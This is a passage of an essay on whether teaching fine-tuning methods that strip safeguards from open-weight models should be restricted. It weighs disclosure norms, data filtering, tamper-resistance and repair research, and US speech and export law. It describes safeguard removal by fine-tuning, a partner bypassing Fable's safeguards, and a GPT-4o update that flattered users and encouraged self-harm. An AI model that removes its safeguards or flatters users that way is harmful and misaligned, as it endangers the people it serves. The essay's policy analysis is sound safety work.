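This reasoning doesn't apply to every field. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and apartment buildings use. The only complete fix was to replace the system in each building. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have been worse, because a centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

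AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to change. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognizing each other by voice. No software update can remove that habit. A detector might help, but using it widely could mean monitoring private calls and wrongly flagging some of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reason from the features of each field and don't count cases, so they can't tell how large that fraction is.

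Even in software, defenders have lost some of their advantage. In the Firefox tests, GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

Open-weight models have no such update system. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about repairs, which work only if the people who have built on a model adopt them. Some of the framework's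 contributors work at Z.ai, the company that released GLM-5.3.

How researchers should disclose a weakness depends on where it is. They can treat one in a hosted fine-tuning service much like a software flaw, by warning the company, waiting for a fix and then publishing. If the weakness is in an open-weight model's safeguards, a private warning can help the developer improve its next model, but existing copies stay vulnerable however long the researchers wait.

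### A policy for the whole field

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that it's fine to publish something because somebody else will soon publish it or because most of it is already in the literature. They think a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose 20 people know the same new method, and publishing it would let 100 more attackers remove a model's safeguards. Once one person publishes it, the other 19 help no additional attackers by publishing it too, so each can excuse publishing by pointing to the others, even though 100 attackers still benefit. Under the rule, each person has to compare what happens if everyone publishes with what happens if nobody does, and so has to count all 100 attackers against publishing.

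The rule is still vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, because one publisher who ignores it undoes the restraint of the other 19. So it is most useful where a field can hold its members to a common policy, or where even a short delay helps.

Someone who teaches an introductory course can't satisfy the rule by saying that one more course changes nothing, even if that is true, because the rule concerns all such courses together. The teacher can still reasonably conclude that everyone should go on teaching, because no policy can withdraw the courses already in circulation. If new courses stopped, attackers would keep the old material, and later students would lose clearer explanations and translations. A new way of removing safeguards is different because it is not yet in circulation, and restraint across the field could keep it scarce for a while.

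Shevlane and Dafoe also advise judging a whole line of research by what it may lead to. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, some people objected that the model's text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but later research began to remove that limitation. Similarly, directions tested on a weak open model today may still work on a much stronger one next year.

### Theory, courses and directions

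Applied to three kinds of instruction, the framework gives different answers:

| | RL theory | Course with code | Directions for removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Yes, from papers and textbooks | Mostly, from other courses and AI agents | Often, but not if the method is new |
| Could they use it? | Only with much more work | Yes, if they supply data and a grader | Easily |
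| Who gains most? | People already skilled in programming and mathematics | People with moderate programming skill | People with little skill |
| What do defenders gain? | A basis for designing better safeguards | The ability to test and repair models | A warning, if the weakness is new |
| Can a defense spread? | There is no particular attack to defend against | Yes, if students apply what they learn | On hosted services, but not to copies already released |

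Teaching RL theory probably does little to help either attackers or defenders. Almost anyone able to use the theory could learn it elsewhere, and they would still have most of the practical work to do.

A course with code is harder to judge because attackers and defenders both include people of moderate skill. Large AI companies and expert attackers learn little from it, but an engineer at a hospital might learn how to check a model that the hospital has fine-tuned. Most students are neither attackers nor defenders, so a large number of lawful students doesn't show that a course improves security. Training a translation model, for example, is useful but doesn't protect anyone. If the effect on security is small and its direction uncertain, it is reasonable to decide the matter on the benefits that Shevlane and Dafoe leave out.

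Instructions for removing safeguards favor attackers most. Following them takes little further skill, and they help defenders only when they reveal a new weakness. Even then, a private report gives the developer most of what it needs. Outside researchers lose something if they can't see the method, but they can still learn from published results, as they could from OpenAI's general account of its gpt-oss tests.

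### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All of these judgments would change if developers could make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. One promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. This could still protect against misuse after someone removed the model's refusals, because the model would contain little dangerous knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion word fragments. The researchers searched every document for terms from a list of biology keywords and flagged the matches. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents for the final stage and put the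 harmless ones back, which reduced the loss in that stage to 4.96%. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

The researchers tested the models with harmless questions on subjects close to biological weapons. When a model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no decline. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training, on about 300 million word fragments, meant to restore the missing knowledge. This was more than ten times as much as models withstood when developers had added safeguards after the main training. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back either, so a filtered model is much less likely to lose this protection by accident.

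O'Brien and colleagues question whether 10,000 steps is enough, calling it "not a very large amount". Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that undoing the filter costs about $50 in computing, assuming the person already has suitable data.

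Obtaining the data may be the main barrier for attackers. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, even though the material was fairly harmless. A general course doesn't supply such data. But Maiwald and colleagues add that some people may also lack the skill to fine-tune a language model, which a course does teach. An attacker needs little instruction to remove the refusals from a model trained on unfiltered data, but has to teach a model trained on filtered data the missing subject. Successful filtering would therefore make fine-tuning instruction more valuable to attackers than it is now, while making their task harder overall.

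Later results are mixed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments about medicine, their stand-in for a dangerous subject, from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

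Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training a model to be bad at medicine. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them at regular intervals to train the model against predicting such text correctly. In a model with about a billion parameters, restoring the lost knowledge took 2.09 million word fragments, 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. In their smallest model, the ratio was only three. But 2.09 million is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion fragments used to train the model originally. The method also made the model somewhat worse at biology, which developers of a scientific model might not accept.

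Maiwald and colleagues were less encouraged by models that work with proteins instead of text. Filtering out viral proteins made their models worse at predicting features of viruses, with almost no effect on other proteins. But restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model, with three billion parameters. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that filtering itself explains the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance*. They show that removing information from a model does not guarantee that it will resist later training.

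Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues report that it seems to work when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. They note that OpenAI's filtering of the data for gpt-oss proved ineffective, so the details of the method may matter a lot. It is also unclear whether filtering could separate hacking from computer security, since the two rely on much of the same knowledge. This is a serious gap because the evidence of danger from open models is currently strongest for hacking.

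### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also try to safeguard a model after it has learned something dangerous. Unlearning methods suppress the knowledge. Other methods expose the model to simulated tampering during training so that real tampering will have less effect. Tamper resistance is the degree to which safeguards survive tampering.

According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers test them, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and O'Brien led both this review and *Deep Ignorance*, so they have some stake in the comparison with filtering, but the same problem appears in tests across many models.

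*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Casper also co-wrote, tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama model that other teams had strengthened. The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. Every model, including the strengthened ones, reached at least 0.74 after some form of tampering while keeping at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise puts the limit of the best unlearning methods at several hundred steps, and treats better tamper resistance as a research goal.

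Few developers report using these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported testing the effects of tampering with its model, gpt-oss. Other companies may have done more than they reported, but Casper and colleagues think private developers have little incentive to invest in safeguards that can resist only limited tampering.

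### Repairing weakened safeguards

Defenders have much better prospects when the person running a model wants it to be safe. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a handful of safety examples, and other teams have repaired models without further training.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repaired five models that other people had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests in its own field:

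| Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% |

The repair raised the models' refusal rate on harmless requests by at most 1.3 percentage points. The Gemma finance model's score on a reading test fell by five points, but most other changes in ability were smaller. The researchers expect a determined attacker could still get past the repaired safeguards. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports a different repair, in which a small additional model screens requests. This repair reduced harmful responses from 19–31% to below 1%, and accuracy on the models' intended tasks stayed within 1% of its previous level on average.

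Hossain and colleagues point out that such repairs depend on central control over fine-tuning. A company that sells fine-tuning can repair every customer's model, but no one can do so for all the copies on private computers. Those copies are repaired only if the people who fine-tune them know that safeguards can break, test for it and choose to fix them.

Open teaching can therefore help defenders. A course that has students test a model's refusals before and after fine-tuning, then repair any damage, would reach the hospitals and small firms most likely to weaken safeguards by accident. The DeepLearning.AI course already teaches students to test their models by attacking them. Some caution is still sensible because Chhabra and colleagues built their repair on research that had also shown how to remove refusals. A teacher can give students a finished repair tool and a set of test questions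 without explaining that research in detail.

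## Whether a restriction on teaching could be lawful and enforced

Teachers can choose to leave out the details of an attack, but a government that forced them to would be restricting speech. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most teaching, even about dangerous subjects. American courts have considered the design of a hydrogen bomb, encryption programs, a manual for contract killers and training in the law for terrorist groups. None of these cases involved AI, but they suggest which restrictions on a fine-tuning course a judge might accept.

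### Stopping a lesson in advance

The hardest restriction to defend is a prior restraint, an order or licensing rule that stops speech before it reaches an audience. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and lawyers have treated that phrase as the test since.

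The government did temporarily win one such case, *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone works it out, even if they used only public sources. The judge reasoned that people killed in a nuclear war could no longer exercise free speech. About six months later, another newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it.

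In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) ask whether the US government could classify AI research in a similar way. They favor restricting dangerous AI, but they doubt that a court would allow this without hard evidence. The government knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI in 2025. The hacking campaigns of 2026 have made the danger easier to prove, though the attackers Anthropic described used hosted models and didn't need a fine-tuning course.

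The government would have a weak case for a prior restraint on an ordinary course. The magazine article described one weapon, but any harm from a GRPO lesson depends on what a student does later, so the government could hardly call the damage direct or immediate. It would have a stronger case for restraining the first publication of a new way to strip the safeguards from a model that could already help someone build a weapon.

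Instead of banning the teaching, the government could require a license to teach. Courts accept some licensing of speech, and Mark and Scher list the safeguards courts expect: clear standards, prompt decisions, a right to go to court, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. But a license that depended on what a lesson says would regulate its content, so it would usually have to pass strict scrutiny. The government would need a compelling reason, and the rule would have to restrict little more speech than that reason required. Preventing terrorism is a compelling reason, but a license for every RL course would probably fail the second requirement, because it would burden thousands of harmless students while leaving attackers free to use old textbooks, AI agents and models that someone else had already modified.

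### When the lesson contains a program

A course that includes code raises a further problem, because a program both explains a method and carries it out. American courts first dealt with this in disputes over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle when the government required a license to export such software. He argued that the rule prevented him from teaching the method, presenting it at conferences or posting it online. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion doesn't bind other courts. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing could take place.

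The facts of *Junger v. Daley* (2000) are closer to teaching a fine-tuning course. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, taught a class on computers and the law and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing such code without a license but needed one to post the programs. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code does when someone runs it.

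Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train AI models, which engineers discuss and universities teach. They think it probably doesn't protect a model's weights, since nobody communicates ideas through billions of numbers. But they show that courts have often upheld rules aimed at what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), for example, the Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for removing the copy protection on DVDs. Federal law bans the distribution of tools designed mainly for that purpose.

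Congress could write a similar ban on programs designed mainly to remove a model's safeguards, and the government could defend it as a rule about the program's function. The comparison is imperfect because copy protection guards someone else's property, whereas developers of open-weight models often permit people to modify them. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples can also remove safeguards by accident, so the same few lines of training code could be used for a translation project or an attack. Whether the ban covered a program would depend on the words "designed mainly", just as Hugging Face's moderation depends on what a model was "designed" to do.

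### Teaching people who mean harm

The government has much more power over a teacher who wants a crime to happen. In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual published by Paladin Press. The victims' relatives sued Paladin, and in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not block the lawsuit. Paladin had made the unusual concession, for the sake of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book and knew they would. The court suggested that foreseeing misuse might not be enough on its own to make a publisher liable. The parties settled before trial.

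A textbook author who realizes that some reader might train a harmful model therefore faces much less legal risk than Paladin did. Someone who advertised a safeguard-removal guide to fraudsters would face more, because the advertisement would be evidence of intent.

Federal law forbids giving training and other "material support" to foreign groups that the government has listed as terrorist organizations. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach two listed groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, how to resolve conflicts peacefully. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld the ban, partly because help with lawful activities can free a group's resources for violence. The government did not have to show that either group was about to attack the United States.

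Mark and Scher see the decision as support for controls on releasing dangerous open-weight models, because a released model could also save terrorists effort. The decision offers less support for restricting teaching, because the ban covers only help that someone gives to a listed group or coordinates with it, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently. A coach who knowingly taught RL fine-tuning to such a group could face prosecution even if every exercise was about arithmetic, but a professor would not face prosecution just because a member of the group watched a public lecture online.

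The best existing model for a narrow law is 18 U.S.C. 842(p), a federal statute about explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), it outlaws teaching or distributing information on how to make or use these weapons if the teacher intends someone to use the information in a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient plans to do so. A chemistry lecturer without that intent or knowledge commits no offense, even if the lecture would be useful to a bomber.

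The statute took three Congresses to pass, partly because of First Amendment concerns. The Congressional Research Service explains that it gained support from a U.S. Department of Justice (1997) report to Congress, which concluded that manuals for terrorists were already easy to find. Congress still passed the statute, which makes it a useful precedent, because a law of this kind doesn't depend on keeping anything secret. The public availability of information is a good objection to banning courses, but it doesn't excuse someone who knowingly helps a would-be murderer.

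As it stands, 842(p) would cover few misuses of fine-tuning. Helping someone train a model to design a biological weapon might count as teaching how to make one, but the statute generally would not cover helping someone train a model for fraud or hacking, because neither involves the listed weapons. An abridged edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* suggests that courts could read the statute fairly broadly, for example to include advice on obtaining ingredients, and that prosecutors could also use conspiracy and aiding-and-abetting laws.

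### What the export rules leave out

The Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, cover technical information as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so a class with foreign students could in principle be an export.

In practice the regulations don't cover most teaching. They don't apply to published information, meaning anything that anyone can obtain and pass on, such as a library book or a public website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this exclusion to First Amendment values. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) also excludes technology and software that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, but not controlled technology that researchers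 receive to do the work.

University courses have their own exclusion from the export regulations. A U.S. Department of Commerce brochure gives the example of a professor who teaches foreign graduate students how to design and manufacture very fast computer chips. The professor needs no license, because the regulations don't cover instruction in an academic institution's catalog courses and teaching laboratories. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* says this applies to teaching in the United States or abroad, even when the information concerns controlled items.

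Ordinary fine-tuning instruction therefore falls outside export control. Lambert's free textbook is published, and a university's RL class is a catalog course. The university exclusion doesn't cover a commercial course, but the course's contents probably count as published if anyone can enroll. Private coaching fits none of these exclusions, but a coach would need a license only for passing on controlled technology, and general RL methods have been public for years.

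The exclusions could become narrower. Since 2020 the regulations have kept control over certain files that a machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame, even when they are posted online. A similar exception could conceivably cover ready-to-run programs that strip safeguards. It would not restrict written explanations, which might help it survive in court, since Mark and Scher note that judges have upheld restrictions on software for making untraceable "ghost guns".

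The United States has also tried to control models directly. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* put the weights of certain advanced closed models under export control. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the framework exempted published weights and nearly all models derived from them. A fine-tuned version lost the exemption only if the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on mathematics used an estimated 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the first figure. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

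### The order against Anthropic

A year later the same administration used export law to restrict access to AI models in a way no government had tried before. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required the company to get a license before giving access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

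Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives two accounts of why this happened. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that made Fable usable as a "cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

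The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS impose a license requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, the Commerce Department had regularly used such notices to stop sales of chip technology to particular customers, but never to cut off all foreigners.

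Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither power obviously justified requiring a license for someone like a Canadian accountant.

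The main legal dispute was over whether using a model on someone else's server is an export. BIS had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export as long as no source code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the government already had that power. Harvard Law Review adds that a user who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable form as an export, even though a skilled engineer can, with enough work, reconstruct source code from it.

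Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. He thought export law fit a model's weights best but might also cover particular answers from the model, because the regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This reading comes closest to covering a lesson, since a detailed lesson can also be necessary information. But Lutnick's letter did not rely on it, and a public lesson would still fall under the exclusion for published information.

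The order lasted 18 days. On June 26, Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had already sued to overturn the order. On June 30, the Commerce Department withdrew it entirely (Miller, 2026). *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion piece, attributes the reversal partly to people being able to get comparable abilities elsewhere, though Anthropic had also agreed to add safeguards.

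The episode shows how quickly officials can change approach. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that explicitly rejected mandatory licensing of new AI models, as Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) points out. By October, Conner was describing an unpublished federal framework as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

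The Fable 5 case also shows why the same tool would work badly on teachers. One letter was enough to shut off Fable 5 because one company controlled access to it. No company controls access to a method that appears in hundreds of papers and courses. Just Security has described export rules as a system for fixed information that passes between known parties, a description that fits private coaching much better than a public website.

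Open-weight models fall somewhere in between, and according to Khawam, the success of export controls on them depends on finding the right chokepoints. Because published information is excluded, the obvious candidates are the developer's decision whether to release a model and, after release, the advanced chips and rented computers people need to run the largest models. A government could control either without restricting teaching, and chip controls wouldn't stop anyone from reading a chapter on GRPO. Similarly, the EU's AI Act places duties on some people who modify models but not on people who teach the method.

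### Finding and defining the forbidden lesson

A country that banned certain lessons would have trouble keeping them out. A student could read a copy on a foreign website or have an AI model translate a foreign textbook within minutes. Many tutorials appear under pseudonyms, so officials who found one might not be able to identify its author. Conditions on government grants have some force in biology, but they would not affect hobbyists, who do not receive grants.

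A national ban could also send students to courses abroad. Another Just Security article argues that shutting down American work on open-weight models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones. A ban on American courses would probably have a similar effect, and American officials would then have even less influence over what students were taught about safety.

Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect to do some good. If a ban drove a new guide off the best-known websites, some people with little skill or patience might never find it. But officials would first have to decide which guides to remove, and every way of defining them has a drawback:

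- A definition based on the method, such as RL fine-tuning, would cover medical and translation projects.
- A definition based on the subject, such as removing refusals, would cover safety research and courses on repairing damaged models.
- A definition based on the effect would cover almost any course, because 100 ordinary training examples can destroy a small model's refusals.
- A definition based on the teacher's intent would spare all of these, but it would also spare a careless author who publishes a dangerous guide without wishing anyone harm.

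Even a small error rate would hurt lawful teachers. Suppose a country has 10,000 lawful fine-tuning lessons and 50 forbidden ones, and its inspectors flag 90% of the forbidden lessons but also 5% of the lawful ones. They would catch 45 forbidden lessons and wrongly flag 500 lawful ones, so fewer than one in twelve flagged lessons would break the rule. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever forbidden lessons are rare. Careful lecturers would drop anything that might attract an inspector, probably starting with the material on how safeguards fail.

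### Three tests of a draft rule

A legislature that wanted to avoid these problems could adapt 842(p). A simple version might make it a crime to help another person fine-tune an AI model if the helper intends someone to use the model for a serious violent crime or a serious attack on computer systems, or knows that the person plans to do so. A broader rule might instead forbid anyone to publish directions for removing a model's safeguards without a license. The two rules give different results in three imaginary cases:

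| Case | Rule based on intent or knowledge | License to publish directions |
|---|---|---|
| University course on GRPO | Lawful | Lawful, unless an exercise shows how refusals disappear |
| Blog post with code for removing refusals | Lawful, unless the author means to help criminals | Illegal without a license |
| Private coaching of someone with a stated harmful aim | A crime | Probably lawful, because the coach publishes nothing |

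Suppose the university course has 200 students and uses arithmetic problems. The lecturer may well suspect that somebody will eventually misuse the method, but a general suspicion isn't knowledge of a particular student's plan. If a student described such a plan after class and the lecturer kept helping, the lecturer would break the first rule. The licensing rule would be a problem for the course only if it had students test a model's refusals before and after fine-tuning, which is the exercise most likely to help a hospital or a small firm.

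The blog post is the hardest case. Its anonymous author offers a program that removes the refusals from a popular open-weight model and recommends it to novelists and security testers. Under the first rule, a prosecutor would need evidence that the author wanted criminals to use it, such as an advertisement on a fraudsters' forum. The main drawback of a rule based on intent is that, without such evidence, the post stays up and may help many people the author never meets.

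The licensing rule would cover the post, but it would face all the objections to prior restraints, and people could copy the program before an official noticed the post. A ban on distributing the program, like the ban on tools for copying DVDs, might hold up better in court if it did not cover the explanation. The ban would have less practical effect each year, as AI agents become able to write the program from the explanation.

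Private coaching is the easiest kind of teaching to restrict lawfully. Suppose a client tells a coach that the finished model will help lock a hospital's computers for ransom, and the coach agrees to fix the client's grader. A court would have little reason to treat the coaching as protected speech, because the coach is knowingly helping one person carry out a crime. A rule that covered only publication would not apply to such coaching.

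Existing law covers much of this conduct. Prosecutors could charge the coach with aiding and abetting if the attack happens, and with conspiracy if the coach agreed to the plan, even if police stopped the attack. The new rule would mainly fill a small gap worth closing, where the coach knows about the plan and helps without joining it, but the client gets no further than training the model.

The rule would also work only if the helper were human. If a client gave the same job to an AI agent running on downloaded weights, no court could convict the agent.
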